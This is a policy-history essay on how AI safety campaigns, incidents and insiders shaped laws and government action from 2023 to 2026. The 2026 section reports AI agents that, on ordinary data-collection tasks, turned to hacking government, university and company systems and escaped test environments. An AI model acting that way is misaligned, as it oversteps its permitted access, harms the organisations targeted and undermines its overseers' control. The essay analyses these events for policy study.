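The campaign made its first big public demand in an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading company paused.

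Britain announced a taskforce on AI in a review of its security and foreign policy nine days before the date on the letter, so the letter can't explain why the taskforce existed. The aim at first was mainly economic. When ministers gave the taskforce £100 million in April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* focused mostly on growth, public services and "sovereign" capabilities, and presented safety largely as a way to win the trust needed for adoption. It is harder to explain why a body set up to help Britain build and adopt AI ended up testing it for dangers.

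Part of the answer is a meeting Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held on 24 May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak asked them why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit and got each to agree to let British officials test new models before release.

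The dates in this account do not fit, because the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen the declaration before it was published, or TIME's two sources may have merged separate conversations. The UK government's official record of the meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed, so the declaration's publication did not put the subject on Sunak's agenda.

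It probably helped to keep it there. When Sunak announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic" over the declaration and the new chatbots, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). In October, Sunak quoted the declaration in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) and argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously because so many of the biggest developers were warning about them. The speech is unusually direct evidence that a campaign's text reached a decision-maker, although politicians often use speeches to justify what they have already decided. Much of the declaration's force came from the signatures of the developers, including the three chief executives, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

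Leicht gives most of the credit to private access, arguing that Sunak's repeated encounters with prominent safety advocates led to both the summit and the institute. The government's choice of the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce in June supports this account. Two months earlier, Hogarth had written a widely read *Financial Times* article warning of a race to "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce shifted its emphasis to safety, recruited researchers who worried about extreme risks, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Sunak's advisers. Its co-authors included staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so it is hard to separate advocates from companies in this period.

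Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, gave advocates less credit. He said groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he was not sure they had got any better at it. If their efforts had stayed roughly constant, something else must explain why ministers began to listen, and the release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. But ChatGPT could equally have led to a programme about jobs, bias or copyright. Advocates probably had more influence over which worries about AI ministers acted on than over whether they acted at all.

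Companies had reasons to like the outcome too. Sunak ruled out a "rush to regulate" and offered a testing body with no legal powers. TIME reports that officials first asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained network and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request when they realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. Officials also learned from the dispute to stay on good terms with the companies, because the testing depended on voluntary access.

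National rivalry affected the timing. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, but Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes how US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used his summit at Bletchley Park to announce an American institute. She made the announcement on 1 November, and Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute the next day.

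The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the governments at the summit, including those of the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the need to work together on frontier AI safety. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* also credits the summit with an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. These results were mostly stated positions, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had money and staff. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release, with about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. It often did not publish the results or say whether companies had acted on them. Its chief scientist said the tests could find dangers but could not rule them out.

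### Biden's order and the drafters from RAND

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of it concerned matters such as civil rights, workers, immigration and government use of AI. Safety campaigners cared most about Section 4, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was about five times the estimated number of operations used to train GPT-4, so the rule targeted the next generation of models.

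A few weeks earlier, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) had reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Lazzaro (2023), in *Fortune*, called the group's influence covert and stressed its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither article shows that a fellow changed a particular clause.

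The evidence on the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, is much more specific. Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), a repost of another *Politico* story, calls RAND's researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting rules and notes that RAND took more than $15 million that year from a group Moskovitz finances. In a hostile letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee said that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, and that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

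A match on all six is striking, and both sides agree that RAND contributed. But a match can also happen when an outside expert recommends what officials already intend to do. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told the Washington Examiner for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Buchanan was on loan to the government from a university, and he pointed out that Trump had also used the law that allows such loans.

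Biden would very likely have signed some order on AI without these people. His administration had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights about eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, and by July 2023 it had obtained safety promises from seven companies. But without RAND's drafts, the order might well have covered discrimination, privacy and competition with China and left out the reporting rule, with its threshold for frontier models.

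The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished turning the reporting requirement into a permanent regulation. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlasted the order because California's legislators had copied it.

### What California's law lost

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and help write it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on corporate power. This is the clearest evidence linking advocates to the text of an AI bill.

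OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, California State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, and Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist at Stanford. Opponents argued that it would drive developers out of the state and make companies liable for what other people did with models the companies had published openly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made several of them in August 2024, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

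Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend an alternative. On 29 September 2025, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53.

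| | SB 1047, first draft | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Show before training that the model will be safe, or follow strict precautions | Take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| New state body | A division to oversee frontier models | A board with a narrower role | None; an existing emergency office receives reports |
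| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of developing the model | 30% of the cost of the computing | $1 million per violation |

The first draft would have made the state a judge of whether companies were being careful enough. SB 53 makes companies write down their own standard and punishes them for breaking it or for lying about it. For a model that cost $500 million to develop, the largest fine fell from

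0.30 × $500 million = $150 million

to $1 million for each violation. Outside audits disappeared too. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed required one every year from 2026. Wiener put audits starting in 2030 into SB 53 and took them out again before the final vote.

SB 53 kept protection for employees who report dangers. It also added a requirement that companies send California summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Campaigners had reason to welcome this because a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it.

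Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill ignored small models, fits badly with his later decision to sign SB 53. That law also covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The larger difference between the bills is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. Anthropic endorsed it, and most of the leading developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Company opposition is therefore a more likely explanation for the veto, although Newsom never said so, and the experts he appointed had recommended transparency rules of this kind.

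The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that within fifteen months OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Lobbyists may not have needed new arguments to stop SB 1047, which was the first proposal that would have cost their clients much.

### New York's RAISE Act

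New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's SB 53. The new text dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers, so its law is somewhat stronger than California's.

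Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private chat in which nine Democratic state legislators from seven states compare bills and what lobbyists tell them. Bores said he and Gounardes dropped a section on outside audits, which they considered "weakened", partly because members of the chat feared other states would treat it as the most they could ask for. The two legislators planned to put audits in a separate bill.

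The chat also shows that legislators can act on their own initiative, not only in response to advocacy. Bores started the chat because lobbyists were "going state by state" and sometimes telling people different things. By 2025 he and Wiener were acting as policy entrepreneurs, and they might have continued without the groups that had helped write SB 1047.

### Who produced the 99 to 1 vote?

Congress nearly blocked all of this state legislation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill, which contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Some members had not noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the ban.

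According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, left-wing Democrats, trade unions, religious conservatives and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon all objected to the ban. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter because the ban threatened a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they supported Trump's bill but not the provision that took away states' powers to protect their citizens.

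Republicans could pass the bill without Democratic votes only if very few of their own senators defected. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office. Early on 1 July, she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to strike out the ban.

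Far fewer senators opposed the ban than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for safeguards, told Woolf that everyone realised there weren't enough votes to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, and the ban might have survived if Blackburn had kept to the compromise.

Safety groups lobbied against the ban, but most of the recorded reasons for opposing it were not theirs. Paxton wrote about children, and the governors defended states' rights. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that campaigns for safeguards, told Woolf that Hawley had been among the first lawmakers to demand that the Senate "burn this proposal to the ground". MacKenzie's decision to credit a senator is notable because campaigners usually exaggerate their own part in a victory.

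A few months before this episode, Leicht had warned safety advocates against "poisoned wins", meaning state laws and alliances that would associate them with other people's unpopular causes. He thought Texas legislation was very unlikely to shape the future of superintelligence. He may be right about the content of the Texas law, but the law gave a Republican legislator something to defend, and her side's victory left California free to pass SB 53 three months later.

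The victory was defensive. It created no new rule and did not bind the next Congress or the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The reversals of 2025

By the time of the Senate vote, much of what campaigners had won in 2023 was in trouble. France dropped "safety" from the title of the summit it hosted in February 2025 and used the event to attract investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. That same week, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, ending its work on bias. In June, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

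The European Union agreed on its AI Act in December 2023. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for developers of general-purpose models matter more to people worried about superintelligence, and those had already taken effect in August 2025.

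This had several causes. Trump's election changed American policy, and other governments did not want to be left behind by a country that was deregulating. Companies also pushed for less regulation. Safety advocates had relied on winning over a prime minister and a few White House staff, and they had few defenders once those people left. Leicht observed that Democrats hardly protested when Vice President JD Vance disavowed the safety agenda in Paris, and made little effort to protect the institute or Biden's orders.

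However, governments kept more of this work than the changes in names and speeches suggested. Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept its staff, and in June 2025 the government gave it £240 million. The American institute continued to test models. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) points to Britain's part in negotiating the first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. These arrangements had budgets, staff or signed texts, which made them harder for ministers to drop than a slogan.

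### From a pause to a prohibition

The campaign demanded more in public as it lost influence inside governments. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition had no end date, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The second condition would also give the public a veto even if scientists were satisfied.

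Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson, former officials from both parties and Bannon. The list therefore resembled the coalition that had defeated the ban on state laws. The Future of Life Institute has since published totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures, probably from different dates. The smaller total included 5,000 from a parallel petition.

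A poll released with the statement found that 64% of American adults thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the existing lack of rules. These results don't support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because the 95% includes people with no opinion and people who might accept a race with some rules.

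No government had adopted the prohibition by late 2026, although legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to impose one. The statement gave those legislators a demand that famous people on the left and right had already endorsed, but the British bill grew out of ControlAI's own campaign.

### How much did the campaigns contribute?

Placing the decisions on the five stages of change separates how far each one went from how much of it campaigners can claim:

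| Decision | Furthest stage | What remained in late 2026 | Campaigns' likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Committed money, then persistence | A larger budget and a new name | Small for the taskforce, substantial for its focus on extreme risks |
| Biden's order | Binding rule | Revoked; other laws use its threshold | Small for having an order, substantial for Section 4 |
| SB 1047 | Passed but vetoed, so a stated position | Its successor | Very large |
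| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Binding rule | Both laws | Large for their existence, moderate for their final content |
| 99 to 1 vote | Prevented a binding rule | States can still legislate, but Trump opposes it | Small to moderate |
| Superintelligence statement | Attention and stated positions | Bills that no legislature has passed | Large, but with little policy to show for it |

One view is that campaigns mostly shaped the content of decisions that were already likely. This fits Britain and Biden's executive order well. After ChatGPT, the British government and the Biden administration were both going to do something about AI, and advocates who had policy drafts and job candidates to offer influenced what they did.

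How much credit the campaign deserves depends on which decision we mean. To use guessed numbers, suppose Britain was 90% likely to fund some kind of AI taskforce with or without the campaign, but the campaign raised the chance of a public body focused on extreme risks from 25% to 60%. Then the campaign would have made a taskforce no more likely, but would have added 35 percentage points to the chance of a body focused on extreme risks, which is what campaigners wanted.

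The AI Now Institute considers this kind of influence harmful. It argues that concern about existential risk often overshadowed the harm companies were already doing and drew officials away from enforcing existing laws. The advocates probably did not divert the taskforce's £100 million from those problems, however. The April press release suggests that without them, the taskforce would more likely have spent the money on computing infrastructure and pilots in public services.

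In California, the campaign made a law more likely, while companies and Governor Newsom largely determined what it contained. Few politicians were planning to regulate catastrophic risks from frontier models when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which outside groups helped to write. Without those groups, Newsom would have had no bill to veto and less reason to appoint experts, and SB 53 would probably not have existed in 2025.

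## Do campaigns move governments, or do incidents and insiders?

After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the federal government put few limits on AI companies until 2026. That year, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, a researcher's resignation attracted huge attention, and members of Congress wrote the strictest AI bills yet. Campaigners had wanted such rules for years, but so much else happened in those months that their share of the credit depends on the order of events.

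### When disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland did much of the basic research on focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. Officials and companies therefore have little time to prepare their own version of what happened.

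Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers proposed research and safer buildings. Hurricanes struck more often, but no comparable group pressed for prevention, and hearings dealt mostly with relief.

The clearest success followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued since the 1970s about liability for oil spills, including whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Seventeen months after the wreck, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let the state laws stand. Members already had draft bills, and pictures of oil-soaked birds made further delay hard to defend.

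The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant settled much less. The damage was hard to see, and both the industry and its opponents had organised groups ready to interpret the accident.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland examined whether governments learn from disasters and found that these events mostly speed up ideas already in circulation. For example, investigators had criticised private airport screeners for years before the attacks of September 2001, and within ten weeks of the attacks Congress made screening a federal job. If AI follows the same pattern, incidents should determine when Congress acts, and people who have already drafted proposals should have more influence over what it writes.

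### The order of events in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability | Company announcement |
| 2 June | Trump orders a programme to test frontier models before release | Binds agencies; voluntary for companies |
| Early June | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish the Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |
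| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding |
| By 22 July | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Incident |
| 23 July | Members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | Bills, not passed |
| Early August | Officials finish the testing framework but do not publish it | Officially voluntary |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Personal statement |
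| 23–25 September | The public learns of AI agents' attempts on government websites | Incidents |
| Week before 4 October | Trump meets AI company leaders; the White House reaches an accord with companies that autumn | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | Announcement |
| 19 November | Three representatives outline the SAFE AI Act | Outline, then a discussion draft |
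| 3 December | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act | Bill, not passed |
| 31 December | Deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors | Set by the Force, with no new law behind it |

Only the export controls clearly forced a company to change what it offered the public. The table leaves out an executive order of 29 September that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence". That order had legal force but changed a name rather than the rules for companies.

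Each incident needs a date for the event and a date for its disclosure. In May and June, OpenAI agents doing ordinary data collection turned to hacking techniques when they had trouble getting the data. They tried to get into an Australian government health website, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and the statistics site Data USA. The public found out on 23 September, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which summarises reports by the *New York Times*, Bloomberg and the research lab Transluce. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained at the United Nations that OpenAI had taken three months to tell his government.

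Transluce found no evidence that the attempts had succeeded, but Albanese said an agent had reached nonpublic data (Holmes, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*). Australian officials were probably better informed, because they could examine their own systems. On 25 September 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI agents had also targeted American federal sites.

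Nobody in Congress knew about the May and June intrusions, so the intrusions can't have caused the July bills or the reaction to Coxon in early September. They could have affected the White House meeting, which took place within about a week of their disclosure.

### Security concerns and the White House

The administration changed course before any of these incidents became public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to the Mythos announcement in April. Until then, officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and focused on overriding state laws. Trump's June order put the National Security Agency in charge of testing models' hacking abilities. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, the ban forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

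On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that officials had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that do not cooperate. The think tank is critical of Trump but thinks the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

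These steps are strong evidence that security concerns, rather than a campaign or a resignation, changed the executive branch's approach. Officials reacted to a demonstrated ability to hack, a danger they already understood and had agencies to deal with, so they did not need to accept any argument about extinction. Campaigners might reply that their years of asking for tests before release made testing seem an obvious response. That may be true, but intelligence agencies would probably have wanted to examine a powerful hacking tool anyway.

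The July incident also visibly affected Congress. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that a new bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill would also require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu had already signed a statement on AI extinction risk, so the attack on Hugging Face may have given him a good moment to introduce a bill he already wanted.

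Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also mentioned the escape, which had become public that same week. But Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft her bill was based on seven weeks earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes even that interval as remarkably quick for Congress. Houchin could use the incident to promote the bill, but it came too late to be the source of the bill's main ideas. Trahan said that Mythos had persuaded her to support the June draft.

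### Coxon's audience

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options, which made it harder to accuse him of acting out of self-interest.

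Anthropic staff then took the unusual step of agreeing with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but also published a plan to keep building.

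Insiders had warned the public before with far less effect. By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views, which paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, calculated was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. That implies about

169 million ÷ 28 ≈ 6 million views

for Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence and left in 2024. (Views count how often X displayed the posts, so one person can account for several.) Leike was more senior and also accused his employer of neglecting safety, so being an insider can't explain Coxon's much larger audience.

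Coxon wrote more bluntly about death, and his colleagues' replies kept the story in the news. He also resigned after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted that their models had escaped from tests into real computer systems. The Associated Press mentioned those escapes in its story about him. The escapes probably made his warning easier to believe, much as the description of one seemed to persuade people in Engagious' dial tests that summer.

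It isn't clear whether campaigners helped the posts spread. They had strong reasons to share them, and ControlAI had a large network of supporters. But the posts could have reached as many people without campaigners' help, because of X's algorithm, the blunt wording and the replies from Anthropic staff.

Coxon did not prompt the proposals to ban superintelligence either. Alex Sobel introduced the British bill in London on 8 September, hours before Coxon posted that evening in California. Perrigo's article on the British and American bills appeared at 16:13 UTC that day, still morning in California, so the American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, also seems to have been public before the resignation. The campaigners behind these bills were lucky with their timing, because reporters looking for a political angle on Coxon's warning had two bills to write about.

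Coxon's clearest effect was on attention. Five days after Coxon resigned, Schiff (2026) cited the week's warnings from experts and executives, along with rogue AI agents, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He also wrote that he had heard about AI's "existential threat to humankind for years". Schiff was already interested in AI security. On the day members introduced the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) had described a bill to help AI companies share information about foreign attempts to copy their models. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced in December according to Targeted News Service, goes much further. Coxon may have made him more ambitious or only hurried him, but Schiff gives as much weight to the incidents and to years of conversations.

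### What campaigners put into the bills

Campaigners' influence is easiest to see in the text of the proposals. Bullock found that some transparency rules in the Great American AI Act came almost word for word from California's SB 53. The draft also copied SB 53's focus on large developers with revenue above $500 million, a threshold that ArcaMax reported in June. Because SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, some of the federal wording goes back to a campaign that began more than two years before the incidents.

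One clause in the June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed this clause, and Bullock lists child safety advocates among its other opponents. According to Policy Gradients, the 23 July version would give federal law precedence over a narrower set of new state laws, those on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

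By December all three leading bills left stronger state laws alone, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Incidents probably contributed little to the first concession, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a day or two before the narrower bill came out. Coxon had not yet resigned, but the sponsors had heard seven weeks of objections. One of them, Scott Peters, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

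A letter from September makes it possible to check the later changes. On 16 September ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode, Consumer Reports and many other groups in writing to the Senate's leaders. They cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", and set three minimum conditions for a federal law. The bills described by Hashim and colleagues compare with those conditions as follows:

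| Demand of 16 September | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards set by government | No | Government approval before release | Yes |
| Mandatory independent evaluation | Yes, by outside verifiers | Yes, by outside verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| States may go further | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The match is close, but it overstates the letter's influence, because the FRONTIER Act already required independent audits in July and other groups had promoted them too. The head of Fathom, who supported the act, called for a competitive market of independent verifiers in a statement that Capitol Releases published. The letter's demand for binding standards is more likely to have had influence, because the bills that meet it came out after September. Even so, legislators who had watched companies lose control of their models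 might have reached the same conclusion without the letter.

The boldest new idea, in the SAFE AI Act, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of AI research. Campaigners have asked for something like this since the pause letter of 2023, Coxon had just warned about self-improving systems, and George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan had proposed monitoring such systems. The idea could have come from any of these three sources, and nothing published so far shows which one.

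Two of the bill's sponsors have said what made them act. Sara Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Don Beyer cited incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer also asked "experts and safety leaders" to comment on the text, which gives campaigners a way to influence the details even if incidents were the reason he wanted a bill.

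### How the causes combine

These causes may have depended on one another. Take some invented numbers for the chance that Congress produces a strict AI bill in a given year:

| | No serious incidents | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No organised campaign | 5% | 15% |
| Campaigners with drafts ready | 10% | 40% |

Campaigners add 5 percentage points without incidents and 25 with them. Incidents add 10 points on their own and 30 when campaigners are ready. In a year with both, the total rise is 35 points. Removing the campaign would reduce it by 25, and removing the incidents would reduce it by 30. These reductions sum to 55, which is more than the whole rise, so it makes no sense to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%.

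The evidence fits this picture fairly well for Congress. Incidents and Mythos seem to have given members a reason to act, and campaigners had already supplied some of the wording and objected to the parts they disliked. For the White House, security concerns explain much more of the change than campaigning does. Coxon's resignation reached an enormous audience but has the weakest link to any particular decision. It came after the export controls, the testing programme and the first version of the FRONTIER Act, and everyone who cited it as a reason for new rules also cited incidents.

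### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can fairly object that there is little policy to explain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. By early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI Act either. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

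The bills also have weaker political prospects than their number suggests. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The revised FRONTIER Act is more acceptable to campaigners than the original, but Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original with Trahan, has not formally joined it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

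The Super Intelligence Force raises similar doubts. Trump announced it after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its aims include faster growth as well as safety, so it can ask for audits while helping the companies expand. Its deadline for hiring auditors is a more concrete step, but the value of that step depends on who chooses the auditors, what they may see and what happens to a company that ignores them. The government could threaten such a company with export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June, but that is a crude way to enforce an audit.

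Attention can also help the companies. In October Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it could close a policy window that "feels wide open" and prevent stronger rules later. Birkland's work on nuclear accidents suggests that this danger is real, because companies can have drafts ready too.

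The sceptics are right that most of these results are stated positions. But three months is a short time to judge Congress, which took 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill to pass a law on oil spills, a subject it had already debated for over a decade. Congress also has much more to work with than it did in early 2026, because, as Hashim points out, politicians' vague promises to do something about AI have since turned into detailed bills. Democrats take control of Congress in January. If they reintroduce the bills and hold votes, the autumn's events will look more like the first steps towards a law than a burst of publicity.

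### What would settle the question

Dated drafts of the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would help most. If the clause on the pace of AI development was in a draft from August, Coxon cannot have inspired it. If it first appeared in a campaign group's October email, the group could claim to have written it, but researchers would still have to find out whether the staff had asked for it. They could also compare the drafts' wording with campaigners' earlier proposals, as Bullock did with SB 53.

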